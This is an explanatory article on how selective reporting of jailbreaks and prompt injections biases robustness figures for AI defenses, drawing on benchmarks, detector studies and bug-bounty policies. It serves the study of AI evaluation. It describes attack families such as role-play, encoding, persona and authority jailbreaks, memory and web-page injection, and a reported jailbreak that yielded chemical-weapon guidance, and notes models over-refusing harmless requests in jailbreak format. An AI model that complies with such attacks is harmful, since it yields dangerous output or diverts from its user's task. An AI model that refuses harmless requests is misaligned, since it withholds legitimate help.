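# Selection bias in reported attacks and its effect on measured AI robustness

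## What do robustness figures for AI defenses measure?

Robustness, in machine learning, is a system's ability to keep behaving as its developers intended when someone feeds it inputs designed to make it fail. Developers usually state it as a percentage, such as the share of attacks that got through or the share that a filter caught. Most of the attacks they test with come from a stock that other people found and then published, submitted to a company or posted online. Attacks that nobody reported are missing from this stock. If the missing attacks differ systematically from the reported ones, the percentage suffers from selection bias, which is the error that arises when the cases one observes don't represent the cases one wants to know about.

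### Attacks and defenses

The longest-studied attacks target image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. An attacker alters an image so that the classifier mislabels it, and researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards agency NIST, mentions stop signs that a vision system mistakes for speed limit signs.

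Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get output the model's safeguards should block, such as instructions for a weapon. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a wide range of blocked requests, often a reusable text with a gap for the request. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks as attacks by a user against the model's designer, and prompt injections as attacks by an outsider against the user. But *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of injection techniques, also counts text that users type themselves as prompt injection if it overrides the instructions of the application they are using.

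Developers mostly rely on three defenses against attacks. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, typically by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Adversarial training trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. An attack detector is a separate classifier that labels inputs or outputs as attacks or as harmless, so that the operator can block the attacks. Adversarial training and most detectors need example attacks, and developers draw many of these from reported attacks, which are attacks that defenders know of because someone published, submitted or flagged them. Reporting therefore affects many defenses before anyone tests them.

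### Three rates and what they count

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three small models, for a total of 150 cases. The attack succeeded in 144 cases (96%) when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but in 4 (2.7%) when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. One reason for the gap is that some answers merely translated the request back into English, as did 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed from one model.

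Measured robustness also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 1% chance of success. A tester who allows one attempt per request will report a 1% success rate, while a tester who allows 90 and counts any success will report about 60%, since 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A detector's false negative rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a detector that flags everything misses no attacks. The dataset in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries. On a dataset of that size, a detector that missed 156 jailbreaks and flagged 20 harmless queries would have a false negative rate of 4% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Harmless messages vastly outnumber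 attacks in real use, so Piet and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 1% or 0.1% and then measure how many attacks the detector misses.

Every one of these figures depends on a set of attacks. The clearest demonstration comes from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, who scored eight downloadable models against eleven jailbreaks. Overall, 18.65% of the answers under attack were unsafe, compared with 11.08% when the requests came without a jailbreak. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct override commands and two categories of small textual changes all landed between 12.0% and 14.9%. A benchmark made only of role-play would thus have shown the same models as more than twice as vulnerable as a benchmark made only of encodings. (The absolute numbers are rough: the automated grader wrongly flagged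 37.9% of safe answers. A low rate for encodings may also mean only that some models could not decode the request.)

False negative rates also depend on the attack set. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and did not update it for the next nine, and its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% as the attacks changed. The false positive rate depends on the attack set less directly, through the attacks that developers use to train the detector and choose its threshold.

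In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an observed attack success rate as an estimate of the probability of success under a threat model. A threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker has in mind, and what methods and resources the attacker may use. They compare this to a clinical trial. If 65% of the enrolled patients survive three years, that supports a claim about the treatment only insofar as those patients represent the ones who will later receive it. By that standard, a robustness figure quoted without its threat model does not estimate any specific probability.

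A clinical trial can draw its patients from a population that one could in principle list, but nobody has a list of possible attacks. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around 10²⁵⁰ different texts of just 50 tokens (word fragments). Nearly all of them are useless to an attacker, so drawing texts at random would be pointless, and testers instead use the attacks they learn about.

### How an attack reaches a test

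Prompt injection shows how an attack can move from a private report into a research dataset. On 3 May 2022, the security company Preamble emailed OpenAI about a weakness it had found while using GPT-3 for classification tasks, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the disclosure stayed private until 22 September. That same month, Riley Goodside demonstrated the attack on Twitter, as Selvi recounts in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022). By November, Perez and Ribeiro had built PromptInject, a framework for composing such attacks systematically, which they describe in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). Damianakis and Psounis later merged twenty public datasets into one corpus, and five of the templates they labelled in it come from PromptInject.

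Many attacks are never reported, some because nobody tries them. People who look for attacks by making small changes to known ones tend not to try very different ones.

An attack can go unnoticed even when someone tries it. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times, in plain wording. For half of the requests, their stricter grader judged that the answer selected from the 100 complied. Someone who gives up after one refusal would not discover that the same prompt can succeed on another try, whether it is a plain request or a jailbreak.

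Next, the discoverer has to tell someone. Money, credit and secrecy all affect that choice, and some people keep a working attack to themselves. Others tell only the company concerned. Preamble reported its attack only to OpenAI, and for more than four months outside researchers could learn nothing from the report.

Researchers can miss an attack even after it is published. *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreaks in circulation, searched Reddit by labels such as "Jailbreak". On the chat platform Discord, it looked for channels for collecting prompts in the 20 largest servers that came up for "ChatGPT". A jailbreak posted without such a label, or in a small private group, had little chance of being collected.

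The collected prompts are then cleaned, and losses are easiest to count at this stage. Piet and colleagues took 3,219 prompts from JailbreakHub, the collection behind that study. Removing duplicates left 2,674. They discarded 1,036 of these as role-play stories written for a single purpose, sorted the rest partly by telltale phrases and partly by hand, and kept about 900. Their other main source was JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded universal jailbreaks and, after brief vetting, other users voted on them. They extracted 76 distinct jailbreaks from its archived pages, excluding any that needed several turns of conversation. They then drew 3,000 prompts from the 76, sampling in proportion to how many net votes each had or how fast it was gaining them. So roughly three quarters of the jailbreaks in their dataset come from 76 texts, weighted by popularity. A jailbreak could not be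 sampled for a day when its vote count was neither positive nor rising.

Benchmark builders filter reported attacks further. Maple and colleagues include only attacks that work in a single text message and come from research papers, practitioner reports or community submissions. For each attack, they tried various documented configurations on about 15 development prompts and three models, then kept the one that succeeded most often. They implemented twelve attacks but had to drop one from the results because of a limitation in their automated grader, so the content framing and deception category has no score. Keeping the most successful configuration raises the attack success rate, so these filters don't necessarily all make defenses look more robust.

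Damianakis and Psounis also excluded datasets that they could not legally redistribute. They note that the largest collections remain private, including a log of over 40 million submissions held by the security company Lakera.

### Static and adaptive tests

This process usually yields a static test set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defense being tested. Nasr and colleagues observe that evaluations of language-model defenses commonly reuse such lists, whose attacks worked on some earlier model when published. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defense by trying inputs, seeing how the defended system responds, and revising the inputs until something works. Computer security researchers have long treated this as the proper test because they assume a serious attacker will know how the defense is built and have the resources to attack it. Nasr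 and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defenses, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Two practices can be mistaken for adaptive testing. Some developers run an off-the-shelf search algorithm against their defense, such as one that looks for a meaningless string of characters to append to a request. The search finds new strings, but nobody has adjusted it to the defense. Other testers keep their attack list secret, as Maple and colleagues do. Secrecy usefully makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but the list is still fixed in advance.

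Static sets are still useful because anyone who has the list can repeat the test and compare two systems on it. Adaptive tests have their own selection problem because their results depend on who attacked and for how long. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find.

### What "unseen" can mean

Developers often say that a defense stops attacks it has never seen. That can describe three quite different achievements.

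A new instance is a known attack that carries a different harmful request. A detector catches one when it recognises a familiar jailbreak template around an unfamiliar request. Piet and colleagues attached a different harmful request to each template in their data so that detectors could not simply memorise common phrases. A new variant uses the same mechanism but executes it differently, for example with another persona or cipher. Such variants belong to one attack family, a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism. A new family works by a mechanism that is new to the defense. For a detector trained on human-written role-play, a string of apparent gibberish produced by an optimisation algorithm belongs to a new family.

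The size of a test is a poor guide to which of these it contains. Of the templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, 2,000 come from ASB, a benchmark for AI agents. Those templates reuse the same 400 tool names in a few different wrappers and cover only two of the six mechanisms in the researchers' classification. If someone split them at random into a training half and a test half, the test half would consist almost entirely of new instances.

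The boundaries between attack families are a matter of judgement, so the same detector score can describe performance on a new variant under one taxonomy and on a new family under another. For example, a detector might be trained on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, then tested on messages that falsely claim authority. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of attack detectors, puts personas and appeals to authority in one category, so by its taxonomy the test uses a new variant of a familiar family. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families and separates impersonation from persuasion, which would probably make the authority claim a new family. Damianakis and Psounis also separate the two, under "scenario framing" and "social engineering", but concede that merging them would still make sense.

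The classification's level of detail also matters. The MLCommons scheme has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and resisting an unseen mechanism from a familiar family is presumably easier than resisting an unseen family. Some schemes use several axes instead of a single division. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, describes its 22 families along six axes, including where the attack enters and how it unfolds over time, on the grounds that one mechanism label would lose important distinctions. Under that scheme, an injection planted in an agent's memory differs from one on a web page. Damianakis and Psounis would call the memory injection a familiar construction delivered through a new channel. They compared 44 earlier schemes and found no two that divided constructions in the same way. They also found that the median template in the benchmarks they labelled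 combines two of their six classes, so an attack can be partly familiar and partly new. A claim about unseen families is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classification it uses.

It also matters whether an attack is missing from training or from the test. Researchers can keep one family of attacks out of training and use it only for testing. The score on this held-out family provides information about how a defense handles unfamiliar attacks. If an attack is missing from the test, the score doesn't directly measure robustness to it, even if the attack is well known. Damianakis and Psounis found no scenario-framing template in four widely used agent benchmarks, although persona jailbreaks were circulating openly by early 2023.

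Finally, an attack may be unknown to defenders, so they cannot train or test against it. Researchers use held-out families as an imperfect substitute for such attacks, since somebody had already noticed and shared the held-out attacks, and a researcher had collected and classified them. One defender may also know of an attack that another does not. Between May and September 2022, OpenAI knew about prompt injection from Preamble's email, while a company building on GPT-3 could have tested its product against every published attack without learning of Preamble's discovery.

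## How can selective reporting distort a robustness figure?

An attack that a developer doesn't know about can distort a robustness figure in two ways. The developer can't train a defense against it, so it may keep working, and can't include it in a test, so the figure leaves out its successes. The size of the error depends on how much more or less often reported attacks succeed than unreported ones. Survey statisticians have a formula for the same problem when some people don't answer a questionnaire, and it applies to attacks almost unchanged.

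### A formula for the error

Suppose someone could sort every real attempt to attack a system into families. Let pₖ be family k's share of those attempts, rₖ the probability that defenders learn of an attempt from it, and aₖ the share of its attempts that succeed. The true attack success rate is an average over the real-world shares:

true rate = Σ pₖaₖ = E[a]

A tester who relies on reported attacks meets family k in proportion to pₖrₖ instead, so the test gives

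measured rate = Σ pₖrₖaₖ ÷ Σ pₖrₖ = E[ra] ÷ E[r]

The covariance of r and a is defined as E[ra] − E[r]E[a]. It is positive if families with a high reporting probability tend to have high success rates, and negative if they tend to have low ones. Subtracting the true rate from the measured rate leaves

measured rate − true rate = Cov(r, a) ÷ E[r]

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives this identity for surveys, where r records whether a person answered and a is the answer. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) gives a version with probabilities of taking part, which is closer to the one here. Applying the identity to families of attacks requires assuming that reported attacks work as often as unreported ones from the same family.

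In a hypothetical example of the formula, a chatbot faces role-play jailbreaks, encoding jailbreaks and a "hidden" family of jailbreaks that no defender has heard of.

| Family (hypothetical) | Share of real attempts (p) | Reporting probability (r) | Share of reported attacks | Success before defense | Success after defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 0.9 | 83.3% | 80% | 1% |
| Encoding | 30% | 0.3 | 16.7% | 50% | 10% |
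| Hidden | 20% | 0 | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Before the developer adds any defense, the true rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 67%. Reported attacks are five-sixths role-play and one-sixth encoding, so a test built from them gives 75%. The formula gives the same difference of 8 percentage points, since the covariance (0.0432) divided by the average reporting probability (0.54) is 0.08.

Low reporting doesn't distort the figure if it is equally low everywhere. Halving all three reporting probabilities would halve both the covariance and the average, so the test would still give 75%. But low average reporting allows a larger bias. Bethlehem calculates that with a 70% response rate, a survey's bias can't exceed 0.65 standard deviations of whatever it measures. For a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to complete, the limit is 8.61 standard deviations.

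Uneven reporting also distorts the measured success rate little if all attack families succeed about equally often. The measured and true rates are both averages of the same family success rates, so they can't differ by more than the gap between the highest and the lowest. *Guarding the Guardrails* describes a challenge in which people tried to break a model. Participants used impersonation and fictional scenarios in 51% of the adversarial dialogues, but success rates across the seven families ranged only from 9.4% to 17.2%. If every real family fell within that range, no pattern of reporting could move the result by more than 7.8 percentage points. Training a defense on the reports can make the range of success rates much wider.

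### What training on reports does

Suppose the developer now trains the chatbot on the reported attacks. The success rate falls to 1% for role-play and 10% for encoding, but stays at 60% for the hidden family. The test, which uses the same mix of reported attacks as before, now gives a success rate of 2.5%, while the true rate is 15.5%. The covariance has changed from 0.0432 to −0.0702, so the test now underestimates the true rate by 13 points instead of overestimating it by 8. The developer sees a 30-fold improvement, from 75% to 2.5%, although the true rate has improved only about 4-fold, from 67% to 15.5%.

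The change of sign has a general cause. Let dₖ be the amount by which training lowers family k's success rate. Then

new covariance = old covariance − Cov(r, d)

Training relies on examples, so the drop tends to be largest in the families with the most reports. This makes Cov(r, d) positive, which lowers the new covariance. In the example, Cov(r, d) is 0.1134, which is large enough to turn the original positive covariance negative. If the original covariance were zero or negative, the new covariance would be negative for any positive Cov(r, d).

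This argument fails if the defense generalises, so that training on role-play and encoding also stops attacks that work by other mechanisms. How far real defenses generalise this way is an empirical question. But even if the chatbot in the example resisted every hidden attack, the true rate would be 3.5%, still above the measured 2.5%, because encoding makes up 30% of real attempts and only a sixth of the test.

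One result in the MLCommons benchmark may reflect this effect. Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers less often under jailbreaks than when the same requests came in plain form. The researchers suggest that these models may refuse because they recognise features of the jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. A developer could produce that behaviour by training on known jailbreaks, and the model might then also refuse harmless requests in the same format. Alternatively, the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, the automated grader may have erred, or the models may be robust. The benchmark uses only known techniques, so it can't show whether these models would do as well against an unfamiliar one.

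### The same problem in malware detection

Computer security researchers had studied biased samples before they turned to chatbots. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from the field's four leading conferences. Selection bias in the data, which they call sampling bias, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, making it the most common of the ten pitfalls they looked for.

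They also measured its effect, using Android malware. AndroZoo, a large collection of apps, draws on Google Play, several Chinese app markets and other sources. An app picked at random has roughly an 80% chance of coming from Google Play. If researchers keep only apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, a common way to find malware, an app picked from those has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. A dataset built this way will have mostly Google Play apps as its harmless examples and mostly Chinese-market apps as its malicious ones.

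Arp and colleagues trained two published types of detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. The false negative rate rose from 3.6% to 15.4% for the first detector, DREBIN, and from 11.7% to 26.6% for the second, OPSEQS. DREBIN's overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in eleven apps were harmless. The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from.

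This result shows that a convenient source of attacks can make a detector look about four times better at catching them than it is on a different source. The situation differs somewhat from the chatbot example, because the researchers retrained the detectors for each dataset rather than testing a finished detector on unfamiliar malware. *Dos and Don'ts* recommends building several estimates of the true distribution and analysing each separately, but says that researchers can often only reduce the bias.

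Papers rarely warn their readers about such problems. They discussed only 22% of the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues identified in them. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) did a similar review of security research involving language models, using a different list of pitfalls. Every paper it reviewed had at least one pitfall, at least partly, and the papers discussed 15.7% of their pitfalls.

### Why more reports don't help

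Collecting more reports makes the measured rate more precise without bringing it closer to the true rate. With 400 reported attacks, the chatbot's developer would report a rate of 2.5% with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. With 40,000, the margin would shrink to 0.15 points, but the true rate of 15.5% is far outside both ranges.

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". From a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, he estimates that the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and answering the survey was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 2.3 million voters only about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents a case where official records later showed the true figure. A survey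 run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and a US Census Bureau survey had about 75,000. Both overestimated how many adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose, and the larger survey was further off.

### Weighting the reports

The obvious repair is to give each report a weight of 1/r, so that attacks from rarely reported families count for more. In the example, a role-play report would count 1.11 times and an encoding report 3.33 times. This restores the real 5-to-3 ratio between the two families and gives

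(0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%) ÷ 0.8 = 4.4%

That is better than 2.5% but still less than a third of the true rate, because the hidden family has no reports to weight.

The mathematics of reweighting does not cover attacks that have no chance of being reported. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008), which analyzes reweighting in machine learning, assumes that every possible data point has a non-zero chance of entering the sample. Bethlehem traces this condition to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, in which every member of the population must have a known, non-zero chance of selection.

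Toxicity prediction in drug research is a close parallel. Chemists discard some compounds early because they look dangerous, so nobody measures their toxicity, and models that predict toxicity learn only from the compounds that remain. AI systems that propose new molecules may now suggest compounds much like the discarded ones. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, point out that if a safety rule kept a type of compound from ever being tested, reweighting can't recover the missing results. They also warn against assuming that an untested compound is toxic. Likewise, an attack family that nobody reported may be one that doesn't work.

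A very small reporting probability is nearly as much of a problem as a zero probability. Suppose defenders learn of one hidden attack in a thousand, and attackers make 10,000 attempts. The developer can expect about two reports from the hidden family among roughly 5,400, each with a weight of 1,000. If exactly two arrive and the developer tries each once, the weighted estimate will be 3.5%, 13.5% or 23.5%, depending on whether neither, one or both succeed. There is also a 14% chance that no report from the hidden family arrives, in which case the estimate is again about 4.4%.

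Even for the reported families, a developer rarely knows r. The developer can infer only the product of p and r from the reports, so role-play may dominate them because attackers favour it or because people enjoy sharing it. Pollsters estimate the chance of taking part from characteristics such as age or attitudes, but Bethlehem notes that this also requires information about people who did not take part. His comparison for the 2006 Dutch election suggests that weighting can achieve little. Three weighted web polls of self-selected panels missed the parties' seat counts by an average of 1.27 to 2.00 seats, while a survey of similar size that drew its respondents at random from the population register missed by 0.36.

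### Bounds on the true rate

A developer who can't estimate the missing data can still report a range, an approach economists call partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the simplest version, worst-case bounds, as the widest range of values consistent with the observed data, without any assumptions about the missing data.

Suppose the chatbot's developer knows that 20% of real attempts come from unreported families, but not how often those attempts succeed. The reported families contribute 0.8 × 4.375% = 3.5 percentage points to the true success rate. The unreported ones contribute nothing if they always fail and 20 points if they always succeed, so the true rate lies between 3.5% and 23.5%. The width of this range equals the unreported share, so it stays at 20 points however many more role-play and encoding attacks are reported.

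This range is wide but still useful, because it excludes the measured 2.5%. It also excludes the 30-fold improvement. The same method puts the rate before the defense between 55% and 75%, so the improvement is at least 2.3-fold and at most 75 ÷ 3.5, or about 21-fold. If the developer assumes that training did not change the hidden family's success rate, the limits narrow to 3.2-fold and 15.7-fold.

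Additional assumptions narrow the range further, but the conclusion is only as credible as those assumptions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns of the "lure of incredible certitude", the temptation to adopt assumptions one can't defend because exact answers earn more attention. Quoting the reweighted 4.4% as the chatbot's overall rate is an example, because it assumes that hidden attacks also succeed 4.4% of the time, as if the developer had trained against them too. It seems more plausible that a family of attacks the developer hasn't trained against succeeds about as often as the reported families did before training, between 50% and 80% of the time. The true rate would then be between 13.5% and 19.5%.

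The weak point of all these ranges is the 20% figure for the share of attempts that come from unreported families. Nobody can look up that share, and estimating how many such families exist is also hard. With no limit on the share, the upper bound rises to 100%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about the best possible test result. Even if a model produces no harmful output on any number of test prompts, that places no upper bound on harm in use unless one assumes some link between the test prompts and real ones, because all the harm may come from inputs that the test almost never samples. A large public collection of real attack traffic would help to establish that link, but Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

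### Attackers who change families

The 15.5% figure is correct only if attackers keep using the same methods after the developer has blocked most of their attempts, and some will look for other methods. If half the attempts that used role-play or encoding switch to the hidden family, the true rate rises from 15.5% to about 38%. The measured rate stays at 2.5%, because the ratio of role-play to encoding attempts hasn't changed, and the number of reports falls by half. To a developer watching the reports, the defense would appear to be working and attackers would appear to be giving up.

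If every attacker moves to the hidden family, 60% of attempts succeed, which is 57.5 points above the measured 2.5%. Dunn and Beltran divide such a gap into error from selective observation and error from a later change in what the system faces. Here, selective reporting accounts for 13 points and the attackers' move for the other 44.5. A perfectly representative sample of last year's attacks would have removed only the 13 points due to selective reporting.

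The 15.5% measures average-case robustness, which is how a system fares against a stated mix of attacks, while the 60% measures worst-case robustness, which is how it fares against the best attack available. The average is the relevant number for estimating how much misuse a service will see from people who copy what they find online. It is nearly irrelevant for estimating the risk from a capable attacker who needs to succeed only once.

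Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) trains image classifiers to withstand most alterations of a picture instead of all of them, because requiring all tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. This makes sense when alterations arise more or less by chance, but it is riskier against people who choose their attacks. The chatbot would pass a rule requiring it to hold attack success to 10% or less across 80% of real attempts, and the 20% that the rule ignores would be exactly the hidden family of attacks.

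Worst-case figures also need careful interpretation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the non-randomised defenses it tested had close to 0% robustness against adaptive attackers with full access to the model's internals. It adds that the defenses may still be useful in practice, which is reasonable because many attackers have neither that access nor the skill to use it.

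Even the success rate of the single best attack can understate what a persistent attacker achieves. Someone who tries role-play, then an encoding, then a hidden attack on the same request would succeed about 64% of the time in the example, if the three outcomes are independent. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested many settings of two automated jailbreak methods and found the same effect within each method, because the best setting missed requests that other settings could unlock. A developer who patches only against the setting with the headline success rate may leave those requests exposed.

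### When reports make a model look weaker

Before the defense, the bias in the example ran the other way: the test gave 75% and the truth was 67%. This is probably common for undefended models, because people share attacks that work. If the chance of reporting an attack is proportional to its success rate, the formula simplifies to

measured rate − true rate = Var(a) ÷ E[a]

A variance can't be negative, so such a collection never makes a model look stronger than it is, and it makes the model look weaker whenever success rates differ. In the example, this kind of reporting would raise the measured rate only from 67% to about 70%, because the three families had similar success rates. Individual attacks within a family can differ much more. If one role-play prompt in ten always works and the other nine never do, the true rate for role-play is 10%, but a list of prompts that have succeeded would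 give 100%. This case violates the earlier assumption that reported and unreported attacks from one family work equally well.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark for AI agents deliberately built from successful attacks. The researchers ran a public competition, filtered the winning prompt injections with a stricter automated judge, and kept up to five for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour, for a total of 4,700. Most of the 19 models they then tested broke the rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. This is strong evidence that a well-equipped attacker can break these agents, but poor evidence of how often ordinary attempts succeed, because the benchmark omits failed submissions and allows many tries at each behaviour.

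Some recorded successes are also due to luck. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain requests many times. With 50 tries each and the model's randomness turned up, 83% of 160 supposedly harmful requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. Anyone who tried a useless trick that many times could have reported it as a jailbreak. Rerunning reported attacks exposes the lucky ones, but it can't recover failed attempts that went unreported.

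Selecting for success also distorts comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied language-understanding tests that keep only the questions a particular model finds hard. Scores fell for models in general, but in smaller experiments with questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's scores fell disproportionately. Attack collections may well have the same effect. If a developer collects successful attacks on one version of a chatbot and uses them to compare it with the next, the new version has an advantage even if it is no safer overall. The advantage is larger if the developer also trained the new version on those attacks.

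## Which attacks get reported, and which do not?

Whether defenders learn of an attack depends on whether the person who finds it tells anyone, and on which reports companies will accept and pay for. Companies' decisions are easier to study because many companies publish their rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no way to report a security flaw to 36% of them, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI-specific flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them. Fourteen mentioned prompt injection, and ten of those accepted it.

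Besides formal reports, defenders learn of attacks from forum posts, competitions, academic papers and the feedback buttons in their own products. Different people contribute through each channel.

### Posts, games and papers

Anyone can post a jailbreak, and the usual reward is attention, which probably favours attacks that strangers can copy and enjoy. Single-purpose role-play stories made up more than a third of the public collection that Piet and colleagues cleaned. *Do Anything Now*, the study behind that collection, also found a few unusually persistent posters, with 28 accounts refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Its English search labels probably missed many posts in other languages, so the collection is poor evidence of what circulates outside English-speaking forums. People who want to keep using an attack also have a good reason not to post it, since developers can read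 the same forums.

Red-teaming games and competitions offer points or prizes for breaking a model under set rules. They attract hobbyists as well as professionals, and the organisers can record failed attempts, which people rarely post. But the organisers choose the target and define a win, and a player with one working trick has little reason to look for another. Habit may partly explain why players in the *Guarding the Guardrails* challenge relied so heavily on impersonation and fictional scenarios. Failed attempts can also be left out later, as they were from the agent benchmark that kept only a competition's winning prompts.

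Academics need something new to publish, and they often study very different problems from those that reach the news. Piao and colleagues compared papers at four leading security conferences with a public database of AI incidents. Attacks that copy a model by querying it, or that reconstruct its training data, made up a quarter of the AI security papers from 2020 to 2024. Model theft and adversarial examples together accounted for less than 10% of the reported incidents at the companies in the study, while toxic content and false information accounted for 47%. Neither source is a fair sample of real attacks. The database relies on journalists and volunteers, who rarely hear of undetected thefts.

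Developers may not treat a published paper as a report. According to Futurism, two academics, Fire and Rokach, contacted the developers of leading models about a universal jailbreak. Some never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programs.

### Feedback buttons, forms and email

Any chatbot user can press a feedback button, but nobody earns anything by doing so. Google relies on this route for jailbreak reports. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that in-product feedback includes details Google's safety teams need to diagnose a problem, such as the model version and the user's context. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they tried the buttons. They could label an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it, and Google did not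 acknowledge the report.

People press a feedback button when they dislike an answer, but someone who has just jailbroken a model got the answer they wanted. Ordinary users surprised by harmful output therefore probably report it much more often than attackers who worked to get it.

Open forms and email addresses let the sender describe a method. In May 2025 Anthropic put up a public form for universal jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The company promised to contact the sender within seven days if a submission worked, but promised no payment. xAI, now SpaceXAI, directed jailbreak reports to an email address in a contact file valid until June 2026. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received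 only an automated reply. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously." One case doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, but a finder who gets no further reply has little reason to write again.

### What the bounties pay for

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report a flaw. OpenAI has changed its biology bounty several times. OpenAI (2025) opened the first one in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user. It offered $25,000 to whoever first found a single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions on biological and chemical hazards, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes a month later. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) narrowed the terms to five questions, dropped the prize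 for using several prompts, and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The announcement omits the earlier condition that only the first one qualifies. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the April terms, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

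OpenAI opened a separate, general safety bounty to the public in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent if they work at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. In older bounty rules, OpenAI said that model safety problems are not discrete bugs it can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a separate form.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that gets past the company's attack detectors and draws detailed answers to a set of biology questions. Participants must apply and sign an NDA, and they may not discuss a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Some of Anthropic's bounties have covered defenses that outsiders couldn't otherwise test. For example, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a bounty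 for detectors that the company had not yet deployed.

Anthropic's cyber program accepts jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, but pays nothing for them. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the program after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend Fable 5.

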